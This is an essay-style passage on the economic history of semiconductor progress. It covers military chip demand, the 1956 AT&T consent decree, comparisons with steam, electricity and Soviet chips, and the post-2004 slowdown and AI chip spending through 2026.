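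Many early chips cost more than $100. By November 1965, industrial customers could buy a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar (Electronics World, 1965). These prices are for different products, because the armed services insisted on parts that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation. In the mid-to-late 1950s, the services paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did.

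The government helped mainly as a customer. It paid high prices for the first chips, and its large orders let manufacturers learn how to make them more cheaply. It also wanted a second company to be able to make each part, which spread know-how through the industry. Its own research programmes helped less. The Army spent $26 million on one method of miniaturisation between 1957 and 1963, and the Air Force and Navy tried others, but none of these programmes produced the chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, who built the first working version in 1958, had no government funding, though he knew the armed services wanted smaller electronics.

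When Moore published his forecast in 1965, the government was still buying 72 per cent of all chips, so the early doublings he had noticed happened when there were few other customers. By 1975 the government was buying only 8 per cent of American semiconductors of all kinds, yet the number of components on a chip had kept doubling roughly every year. This fits poorly with the idea that a variety of buyers set the pace, and better with the idea that total spending mattered, since private customers replaced the government's money many times over.

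Computing's usefulness did not cause the Moon race or the nuclear arms race, so in that respect the chip orders from Apollo and Minuteman were an accident. But the agencies chose chips because they needed small, reliable computers. A 1952 study found that 60 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of faulty vacuum tubes, and by the late 1950s all three services were paying for research into miniaturisation. Without Apollo and Minuteman, some other military project would probably have bought chips within a few years. Computing's usefulness would eventually have created a market for chips anyway, though nobody can say how much sooner the orders created it.

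The military also influenced which material the industry used. Early transistors used germanium, which works over a narrower range of temperatures than silicon. The armed services wanted transistors for harsher conditions and became major buyers of the silicon ones that Texas Instruments introduced in 1954. Silicon later proved especially suitable for chips because manufacturers can grow an insulating layer of oxide on its surface. Demand for heat-resistant equipment had given the industry early experience with the material it would use in chips for decades. Even without that demand, engineers would probably have chosen silicon for its advantages once they began making chips.

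### The lawsuit against AT&T

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better switches and amplifiers for telephone networks. In January 1949 the US government sued to break up AT&T's Bell System, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without charge, except to a few large companies that already had their own agreements with it. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

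Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tested whether the decree encouraged other companies to build on Bell's inventions. Inventors still had to cite Bell's patents when they built on them, so citations gave a rough count of follow-on inventions. The study matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 others from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations by 1949.

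Citations to the two groups moved closely together until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 per cent more than they would have without the decree, judging by the comparison group. The increase began a year before the decree, but in May 1954 Bell had offered to license its patents to everyone, so companies could have anticipated the decree. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, another study of the decree, estimated an increase of only 7 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

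Most of the increase came from individual inventors and small, young companies, which cited Bell's patents 32 per cent more often, against about 6 per cent for everyone else. But almost all of it occurred outside telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories, so a newcomer with a better telephone had few potential buyers. In the 2020 journal version, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase only outside that sector.

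The effect of this accident therefore depended partly on the transistor's wide usefulness. If the transistor had been good only for telephones, free access to its patents would have achieved little. The decree also helped technologies that had nothing to do with computers. In the five years after it, patent applications in the fields where Bell had to license patents rose by about 25 per cent relative to similar fields. The increase remained significant when Watzinger and colleagues left out all computer patents. Something else must explain why computing then improved so much faster than most other technologies that benefited.

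The decree came too late to explain how the transistor first spread. Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power during the lawsuit, so they began licensing the transistor on standard terms in 1952. That April, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course on the technology. Thirty companies then bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. Citations to Bell's transistor patents started rising in 1953 and were about 52 per cent higher than expected over the rest of the decade. They did not jump in 1956, when the royalties fell to zero.

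Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking the 52 per cent at face value, because patents on such an important invention might have pulled ahead of others anyway. Fear of the lawsuit may not have been Bell's only motive for sharing the technology. Jack Morton, who led Bell's work on mass-producing transistors, wanted to share it so that Bell could benefit from other companies' advances. That reason applies to any invention with many possible uses, and would have applied without a lawsuit.

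Moore said the lawsuit had allowed independent chip makers "to really get started". He linked Bell's licensing policy to the departure of scientists such as Gordon Teal, who went to Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, who founded a semiconductor company in California. But departing staff do not seem to explain the wider rise in citations. After the decree, citations rose among inventors with no connection to Bell but fell, relative to the comparison group, among former Bell employees and their co-inventors.

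The lawsuit is the better candidate for a historical accident, since it concerned telephones and began before anyone had built a computer with transistors. It probably brought more companies into semiconductors, and sooner. But citations measure how many inventors built on a patent, not whether chips improved faster or more steadily because of the lawsuit.

### Steam

If wide use were enough to make progress fast and regular, other general-purpose technologies should have improved much as computing did. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam power in Britain, including fuel, labour and the engine itself. The cost fell from £33.50 in 1760 to £4 in 1910, a factor of about eight in 150 years. Adjusted for changes in the general price level, the decline was very uneven.

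| Period | Average yearly fall in the real cost of steam power |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 2.8% |
| 1800–1830 | about 0% |
| 1830–1850 | 1.2% |
| 1850–1870 | 3.5% |
| 1870–1910 | 1.7% |

A forecaster who extended the trend of 1760–1800 would have expected the cost of steam power to fall by more than half by 1830, but it hardly changed. The trend of 1830–1850 implied a fall of about a fifth by 1870, but the cost halved. Crafts concluded that there was "no equivalent to Moore's Law in the age of steam".

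These are rough estimates. They describe a textile mill in an area with cheap coal, except for the 1760 figure, which is for a mine engine. Crafts also assumed the figure of zero for 1800–1830, because mill owners' costs had risen slightly in real terms while engines in Cornish mines had improved. The estimates cover only six dates in 150 years, so they cannot show how much costs varied from year to year. But American costs fell by a similar amount, just over 80 per cent between the 1820s and the 1890s, or about 2 per cent a year.

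Progress in steam power stalled because the next improvement was not ready. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, used steam at low pressure. High-pressure engines burned much less coal. Cornish mines used them early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive there, but they did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Engineers worked much harder on high pressure after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel. In the 2004 version of the study, Crafts dates steam's greatest effect on British growth to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

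Naik could reply that steam was not yet widely useful when it stalled. In Britain, water still supplied as much power as steam in 1830, and even in 1870 mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power. But steam did not improve faster as its use spread. Between 1870 and 1907, steam power in use rose from about 2.1 million to 9.7 million horsepower, yet its cost fell only half as fast as in the previous twenty years.

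Physics also left steam less room to improve. Engines before Watt's needed about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed about 2. (Crafts prints these as yearly amounts, but they are hourly.) A pound of coal contains enough energy for roughly five horsepower-hours, so no amount of demand could have made engines more than about 150 times as efficient as the early ones.

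### Electricity

Electricity is a better test because it spread more widely than steam, and in some ways more widely than computing. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared how American industries adopted electricity and information technology. Fifteen branches of manufacturing took up electric power at about the same time, and by 1929 nearly 70 per cent of homes were connected. Information technology spread less evenly. By 1975 computers and software made up more than 5 per cent of the capital in six of 62 industries, while some others hardly used them until after 1985.

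Yet computers improved far more. Relative to consumer prices, the price of electricity fell about tenfold between 1903 and 2000, and the quality-adjusted price of computers fell about 10,000-fold between 1960 and 1999. These declines average about 2.3 per cent a year for electricity and 21 per cent for computers, a ninefold difference. Jovanovic and Rousseau exaggerate the difference in yearly rates when they say that information technology became cheaper at least 100 times faster. If the breadth of a technology's use determined how fast it improved, one would expect electricity to have improved faster than computers.

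The comparison is somewhat biased against electricity. A kilowatt-hour was the same product in 2000 as in 1903, so its price doesn't reflect improvements in motors and appliances, whereas the computer index is meant to account for improvements in the machines. Electricity's progress might look more impressive if measured by the cost of washing a shirt or lighting a room. The computer index also joins one series covering mainframes and smaller machines to another covering only personal computers, and the two are not strictly comparable.

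These prices also cannot show which technology improved more steadily. For the years before 1926, Jovanovic and Rousseau had electricity prices only for 1903, 1907, 1917 and 1922, and they filled the gaps by assuming constant growth. This would make the series look smooth even if prices had fluctuated. The records do show that two technologies with very broad markets can improve at very different speeds.

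Fast improvement may have slowed the spread of computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that buyers had reason to wait because the same money would soon buy a much better machine. If so, comparing how widely people used two technologies at the same age could understate how useful the faster-improving one was.

### Chips in the Soviet Union and East Germany

The physics of chips was the same in the Soviet Union, and computers had just as many potential uses there, but the country made few of them. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that the Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with about 16,000 in the United States.

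The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the American lead by comparing when each country first delivered civilian products that did the same job. The lead was three to five years for the main type of memory chip, four to six for microprocessors and about ten for magnetic disks. Allowing for quality and the number produced would have added at least several more years.

Soviet chip makers were behind partly because they had chosen to copy American designs. In the early 1960s Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor specialist, brought a Texas Instruments chip back from a year's study in Pennsylvania. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes an account of how Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of microelectronics, showed the chip to a group of engineers and had them copy it. By the early 1980s many Soviet microprocessors, and probably most, were modeled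 on American ones. The Soviet version of Intel's 8086 came six years after the original, and the Soviet version of a Motorola processor came seven years after.

Copying makes the pace of Soviet progress hard to interpret. Suppose the number of components on American chips doubles every two years and exact Soviet copies follow six years later. The number on Soviet chips would then also double every two years, but at any given time it would be an eighth of the American number. Soviet progress would look as regular as American progress, but only because American companies had set the pace. A steady lag would not show that physics or usefulness had independently produced the same trend in another country.

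Soviet engineers did some independent work. An American company examined a Soviet microprocessor in 1978, and the CIA took the results as evidence that the country could design its own. Manufacturing was harder than design, because a copied design does not come with a way to make it. Soviet engineers had to adapt American designs to their own factories. They often divided a processor among several chips, which was less efficient but easier to produce than a single chip.

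Buying foreign equipment did not solve this problem either. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a factory it had built in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that stored data in magnetically coated wires. The factory could supposedly produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first eighteen months. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals. By then the Japanese company had stopped making this kind of memory.

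Low production probably slowed learning as well, because Soviet factories had far fewer chances to discover which manufacturing steps were ruining chips. Major American manufacturers said that making chips in very large numbers had helped them find such faults. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

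East Germany started early but also fell behind. According to the abstract of Edwards (2009), in *Die chance genutzt*, it decided to invest in semiconductor research only four years after the invention of the transistor, yet was five to ten years behind the West when the Berlin Wall fell. Marotz (2021), writing for the DDR Museum in Berlin, reports that the country's leaders learned in 1977 that they were as much as nine years behind, and responded with industrial espionage and billions in research spending.

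In 1988 East Germany presented its own one-megabit memory chip, only about two years after Western companies had begun mass production. But it produced few of them, and each chip would have cost about 100 times as much as a Western one. In Farmer and Lafond's records, Western memory costs had been falling by an average of about 36 per cent a year. A hundredfold fall takes about ten years at that rate, so East Germany was about a decade behind on cost.

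Physics and usefulness were therefore not enough. The CIA blamed inflexible central planning, secrecy, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and managers who gained little by taking risks. Customers also had little influence over manufacturers. A Soviet factory might have benefited from better chips as much as an American one, but it could not easily switch to a better supplier. Eastern European customers had few alternatives either, which may be why East Germany's state computer company, Robotron, could keep selling to them. German History in Documents and Images' *Robotron Computer (1970)* says the company exported very successfully within the Eastern bloc even as it fell behind the West in the 1970s.

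This supports a narrower version of Naik's explanation, in which wide usefulness speeds up progress only if users can reward the companies that improve the technology. America's competitive markets did not arise because computing was useful, so one could call them a lucky accident too. But they cannot explain why computing outpaced most other products, because cars and furniture were sold in the same markets.

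The CIA's evidence has obvious weaknesses, since its analysts relied partly on catalogues and fragmentary reports and looked mainly at civilian products. In 1977 East German leaders heard of a gap of up to nine years, which makes the general picture more credible. But neither source gives a yearly record of how many components Soviet or East German chips had, so we can't tell how steady the two countries' independent progress was.

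The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) reports on a conference that predicted the Soviet Union would probably still be five to ten years behind in 1995 and warned that the densest chips were becoming difficult to copy. That difficulty might eventually have shown what Soviet engineers could do by themselves, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

### Too few cases

Steam, electricity and computing are only three technologies, so computing would have a one in three chance of being the fastest to improve even if breadth of use had nothing to do with speed. People also study computing's progress partly because it was so fast. Steam comes close to refuting the claim that wide use is always enough for fast progress, but these three cases cannot show whether wide use is necessary. Solar panels and DNA sequencing are better evidence on that point, because they improved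 quickly with much narrower uses.

The countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to identify one cause. Soviet chip makers had weaker incentives, poorer materials, lower production, more secrecy and less access to Western equipment, all at once. East Germany hardly counts as a separate case, because it shared the same economic system and many of the same customers. Japan's institutions were also quite unlike America's, but its companies could buy foreign tools and sell to foreign customers, and they caught up with American ones. A lack of access and competition is therefore a plausible explanation for the Soviet lag, although Japan differed from the Soviet Union in many other ways.

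Lists of lucky events are also biased, because people usually compile them after a technology has succeeded. Technologies that failed may have had just as many helpful wars and lawsuits, but historians have less reason to look for them. Computing also had bad luck, as when IBM passed over chips for its most important computers and the Army spent millions on a rival way of making electronics smaller. Watzinger and colleagues could estimate what would have happened without the decree because they had thousands of similar patents to compare. The effect of the Apollo programme on the computer industry can't be estimated this way, because there are no similar industries without such a programme to compare it with.

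## Computing after clock speeds stalled and the roadmap ended

Comparing the computer industry before and after about 2004 avoids the many differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Before then, most buyers wanted the same thing, a faster general-purpose processor that could run almost any program. Since then, many of the largest buyers have turned to specialised chips, most manufacturers have stopped making the most advanced chips, and the industry has given up its shared roadmap. If a common interest in one product kept progress regular, progress should have become less regular as that interest divided.

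### A cycle that can run backwards

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) argues that general-purpose processors advanced through a cycle of growth and investment. Early buyers paid for research, better processors attracted more buyers, and those buyers paid for more research. The market grew from a few military and space customers to more than two billion personal computers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories in about a decade.

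The cycle can also run in reverse. If processors improve more slowly, people have less reason to replace them, and manufacturers then have less money for the next improvement. Thompson and Spanuth think this is happening. Annual growth in performance per dollar peaked at 48 per cent but was only 8 per cent between 2008 and 2013. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 50-fold improvement and the second about a twofold one. Processors' yearly gains on a standard speed test also shrank, so the slowdown does not depend entirely on how statisticians adjust prices for quality.

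Buyers started to wait longer before replacing their devices. In 2016 Intel's chief executive said that people were replacing personal computers every five or six years instead of every four. If the number of owners stays the same, moving from four years to five and a half cuts yearly sales by 27 per cent. Americans kept their smartphones for an average of 23 months in 2014 and 31 months in 2018. Slower progress may be only part of the reason, since some owners may have had all the computing they wanted, as Naik suspected in 2014.

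Meanwhile, the cost of developing a manufacturing process and building a factory for it rose by about 13 per cent a year, while the chip market grew by 5 per cent. At those rates, the cost doubles relative to the market about every nine years. Thompson and Spanuth think this is why so many manufacturers dropped out. They count 25 companies with a leading-edge factory in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then decided not to develop the next generation.

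If the market is divided equally, going from 25 companies to four raises each company's share from 4 to 25 per cent, a growth rate of about 14 per cent a year. This was enough to cover the rising costs, but it can't continue for long with only a few companies left. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, on existing trends, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They gave this as a reason to expect the trends to change, probably with new chip generations arriving more slowly.

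### When a specialised chip is worth making

The most common specialised processor is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed to draw images. A typical GPU runs at about a third of the clock speed of a general-purpose processor but does roughly 100 times as many calculations at once. It is much faster at tasks made up of many similar, independent calculations, such as training an AI system, and slower at tasks where each step depends on the one before.

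Suppose a buyer can either keep one specialised chip for *T* years or spend the same money on a series of general-purpose processors, each better than the last. The specialised chip starts out *s* times as fast but does not improve until the buyer replaces it. General-purpose processors improve by a fraction *g* each year. If a year's work by today's general-purpose processor counts as one unit, then over *T* years the specialised chip does

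*s* × *T*

units, and the general-purpose processors do

((1 + *g*)^*T* − 1) / ln(1 + *g*)

A specialised chip that is twice as fast stays ahead in total work done for about 3.2 years if general-purpose processors improve by 48 per cent a year, and for about 16 years if they improve by 8 per cent. At the slower rate, it can cost as much as 16 years' supply of general-purpose processors and still be worth buying. Its maker can charge more for each chip, and so recover the design cost from fewer sales.

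Using a fuller version of this calculation, Thompson and Spanuth found that a specialised chip with a twofold advantage would have to sell about a million units to be justified at the faster rate of improvement, but only 81,000 at the slower one. In 2018, getting such a chip into production with leading-edge technology cost about $80 million, or $80 a chip for a million chips and nearly $1,000 a chip for 81,000. For a chip with a hundredfold advantage, the threshold falls less steeply, from 83,000 to 15,000.

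Thompson and Spanuth expect this to divide computing into a "fast lane" and a "slow lane". Databases would stay in the slow lane because their calculations are poorly suited to specialised chips. Scientists who need an unusual calculation only a few times would stay there too. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips to justify a new design but be unable to organise to pay for it. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, could solve this by paying for the chip and letting many customers use it.

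The split withdraws less shared funding than it first appears to, because specialised and general-purpose chips can come from the same factories and, under the model's assumptions, both have access to the newest manufacturing process. A large customer that switches to a GPU stops funding the design of general-purpose processors but still helps pay for smaller transistors.

### Why joint research weakened

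*Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, examined what happened to the organisations through which chip makers had done research together. Khan, whose supervisors were Erica Fuchs and David Hounshell, drew on interviews and the records of the Semiconductor Research Corporation.

In the 1980s and 1990s, many chipmakers bought tools from an even larger group of suppliers, and nearly all the chipmakers needed smaller transistors made in much the same way. Discoveries spread quickly. IBM spent decades researching copper wiring for chips, and within a few years other chipmakers were using it too, including many that had done no basic research on copper. Big customers also supported joint research, because any improvement in manufacturing would soon reach their computers.

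Khan argues that these interests then diverged. With fewer companies making the most advanced chips, research into the next generation was directly useful to fewer members. Khan cites a count of 29 companies at the leading edge in 2001 and eight in 2015, a less extreme fall than Thompson and Spanuth found. Many other customers were content with old technology. In late 2016, TSMC still made about 10 per cent of its sales from manufacturing processes it had introduced around 2000.

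Some of the largest customers began designing their own chips, including Apple from 2008 and Amazon from 2015. Google reported that its first chip for machine learning was up to 100 times better than commercial chips on certain measures, even though its manufacturer used an older process. A company that can gain so much from its own design has less reason to care whether the whole industry reaches the next generation on time, and no reason to share the design with competitors.

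The market for smartphones grew quickly, but it was less profitable for chip makers than personal computers had been. Phone manufacturers kept most of the profit, and phone chips sold for much less than computer processors made with similar technology. As a result, money for research did not grow as fast as the number of users.

The joint organisations shrank or changed. Sematech stopped operating independently in 2015 and became part of a college in Albany, New York. A separate consortium preparing for larger wafers stalled after Intel and Samsung left. The Semiconductor Research Corporation and Belgium's IMEC began letting members direct their contributions to particular projects. Each member got more of what it wanted, but the work became more like private contract research.

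*The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016), published in *Nature* in February, reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing the law. The last edition of the international roadmap appeared that July. Sematech and the Semiconductor Research Corporation had stopped supporting the roadmap after the 2013 edition, and the Semiconductor Industry Association now withdrew too. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the final edition accepted that the needs of particular applications should guide chip design, rather than one approach to shrinking transistors for everyone.

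The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers started a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, in 2016. The old roadmap concentrated on memory chips and general-purpose processors. The new one covers a wider range of products, each with its own technical needs, and allows that they may use different technologies. This makes it more useful to a company with unusual needs, but toolmakers can no longer use it to find a single date by which the whole industry expects to be ready.

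### Physical limits or divided interests

Physical limits arrived at about the same time as these changes, so the changes are not a clean test of whether shared interest kept progress regular. When engineers shrank a transistor, they could no longer lower its voltage and raise its speed as before. Progress in general-purpose processors would probably have slowed even if every buyer had still wanted the same one.

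The order of events suggests that physical limits started the slowdown. Clock speeds stalled around 2004, when general-purpose processors still dominated. Specialised processors became important later, and 2018 was the first year they supplied most of the added performance in new machines on the list of the world's 500 largest supercomputers. Divided demand could have made the slowdown worse, but it came too late to have started it. Thompson and Spanuth accept this, since in their cycle slower technical progress drives users to specialise.

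Research spending also suggests that physical limits slowed progress. Khan reports that chip makers spent a much larger share of their sales on research in the 2000s than in earlier decades. They should have spent less if they had merely lost interest in improving a common technology. Instead, they tried new materials and transistor shapes, but got smaller improvements for their effort.

Full membership of the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a joint research group, began to fall in the early 1990s, before progress slowed and while the cost of computing was dropping unusually fast. Either membership is a poor measure of cooperation, or the industry managed with less cooperation for about ten years without obvious harm.

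Still, physics does not explain every decision to stop shrinking transistors. GlobalFoundries gave up on a generation of chips that its rivals went on to make, so that generation was physically possible. Some experts Thompson and Spanuth interviewed doubted that further shrinking would be worthwhile for much longer, even where engineers knew how to do it. If nobody takes a feasible step that would be worth more to users than it costs, the cause is probably a lack of concentrated demand.

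Comparing products made in the same factories but with very different sales growth could separate the effects of physical limits from those of demand. If physical limits are responsible, all the products should improve more slowly. If demand matters more, those with fast-growing sales should keep improving at the old pace. The comparison would need to allow for how well each product suits parallel calculation, because heat limits a single fast processor much more than many slow ones.

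Another test is whether the cost of a transistor starts to fall faster after a sudden increase in demand that has nothing to do with manufacturing. If money was the constraint, it should, once the new revenue has funded a few years of research. If physics was the constraint, customers should get more chips but not much cheaper transistors. But the estimates disagree even about when the old trend ended. Khan cites figures that manufacturers began presenting in 2013, in which transistors from the newest processes cost more than older ones, though Intel maintained that its own were still getting cheaper. The estimates mentioned earlier for different chip generations put the first increase in cost per transistor at 5 nanometres, which manufacturers reached in 2020.

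### AI chips to 2026

Companies have bought enormous numbers of AI chips since 2022, creating the kind of sudden demand that the second test requires. The best records, from the research group Epoch AI, show that price-performance and the total computing power sold have grown at very different rates.

Epoch AI estimated price-performance by dividing the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip. Price-performance rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The data are consistent with growth of 36 to 66 per cent a year.

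The pace varied widely around that average. Price-performance rose by only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. For most of the slow period, customers were buying Nvidia's H100, a GPU that Epoch AI estimates cost $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024. Progress picked up when they moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more than those bought in 2024.

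Three years is too short to show that progress has become less steady, especially since the prices of ordinary processors also fell unevenly in the 1980s and 1990s. Over a longer period, the average looks much the same. Nvidia's best chip of 2025 cost about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 counterpart, after inflation, and was about 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or again about 49 per cent a year.

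AI chips therefore seem to have improved about as fast as general-purpose processors did at their peak. The measures differ, because Epoch AI used manufacturers' specified maximum speeds, and real programs often run much more slowly. Even so, dividing computing into specialised markets seems to have slowed one part of it without slowing the rest, as Thompson and Spanuth predicted.

Some forecasters expected much faster improvement. In *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a contributor to an online forum extended a Kurzweil chart that went back to 1900. On that curve, price-performance was already doubling every 0.93 years and would improve about a thousandfold by 2030. Doubling every 1.7 years would improve it only about 17-fold over the same seven years. The curve wasn't a good guide to the next few years, even though it had apparently held for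 more than a century.

Total computing power has grown much faster than price-performance. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Projecting the 2023 rate forward for two years would have given a 36-fold increase instead of about sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

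Most of this growth came from higher spending. In the price-performance data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold each quarter rose about 40-fold.

So far, the money has mostly bought more chips, as we would expect if physics were the main constraint. But it is too early to be sure, because new manufacturing processes take years to develop. Price-performance is also an imperfect proxy for the cost of a transistor, because it changes with chip design and Nvidia's profit margin, neither of which depends on how small transistors can be.

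### Many users and a few buyers

AI has at least ended the slow growth that worried Thompson and Spanuth. Khan, Ahn and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Global Semiconductor R&D Landscape* as the chip industry's largest source of new demand. Epoch AI's figures add up to about $196 billion of spending on AI chips in 2025, compared with sales of $343 billion for the entire industry in 2016, not adjusted for inflation. Much of that money goes to the companies that design the chips, but some reaches the manufacturers, who need it because a new factory now costs around $20 billion (Bown and Wang, 2024), compared with an industry estimate of $7 billion in 2017.

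How broad this market is depends on whether one counts users or buyers. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they do not use all of it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, own very little of their hardware and mostly rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's AI computing power goes to users outside the leading developers.

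The large buyers therefore choose equipment on behalf of their AI customers, roughly as a telephone company did for its subscribers, and the customers benefit without having to agree on anything. This reduces free-riding, because a company that buys a large share of all AI chips can profit from funding the development of a better one. It may also explain why AI has attracted so much investment without a Sematech or a shared roadmap.

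The disadvantage is that demand depends on a few decisions. Suppose that five buyers spend equal amounts, and each buyer's spending varies by 20 per cent a year. If their decisions are independent, the total varies by about 9 per cent. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.8, because they are all responding to the same hopes for AI, the total varies by about 18 per cent, almost as much as a single buyer's spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from investors and lenders, who might all lose confidence together.

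AI chips are less narrow than most specialised hardware. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on forecasting AI hardware, points out that Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed calculation, while AI has no single calculation for engineers to build into a chip. AI chips must therefore remain flexible, so an improvement to a GPU can serve many kinds of AI system. But better circuits for AI will do little for a database, and only improvements in manufacturing are likely to reach ordinary processors as well.

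Even within AI, the largest buyers are starting to want different chips. Nvidia's chips still provide over 60 per cent of the computing power, but Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That single quarter's shipments were ten times the number needed to justify a chip with a twofold advantage in Thompson and Spanuth's model. Google can therefore afford improvements that its rivals cannot use, although it has recently begun selling some of these chips to other companies.

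AI is thus a new broad use of computing with a narrow group of buyers. Spending on AI funds shared progress in manufacturing, as spending on personal computers once did, and much private progress in design. This doesn't guarantee a regular pace, because funding could shrink quickly if a few companies decided to spend less.

### Forecasts of AI as targets

Those companies invest partly because of what they expect AI to become. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares forecasts of AI with Moore's law. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Optimistic forecasts of its arrival attract money and talent, which may bring it closer, and pessimistic ones may delay it. Sarma and colleagues think a shared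 timeline could also help people coordinate safety research, regulation and infrastructure building.

They warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives, so both groups may make the same mistake. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes the financial side of this risk. Companies build data centres expecting future profits, and if those profits come late, the debts and high share prices that depended on them become a problem for everyone involved.

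One important weakness in the comparison with Moore's law is that forecasts of general intelligence have no agreed measure. Suppliers knew from Moore's law how many components a chip should have and roughly when. By contrast, a company that makes chipmaking tools could not plan its next machine around either median date in the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of work.

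A forecast of total computing power would be easier to plan around, because power companies, builders and chip makers could work out what to supply. But buyers can meet such a target for a while by spending more, even if chips hardly improve. Under Moore's law, manufacturers had to make each component smaller and cheaper, and a supplier that trusted the wrong date usually lost a year or two of sales. If the expectations behind AI spending are wrong, several of the chip industry's largest customers could cut their orders at the same time.
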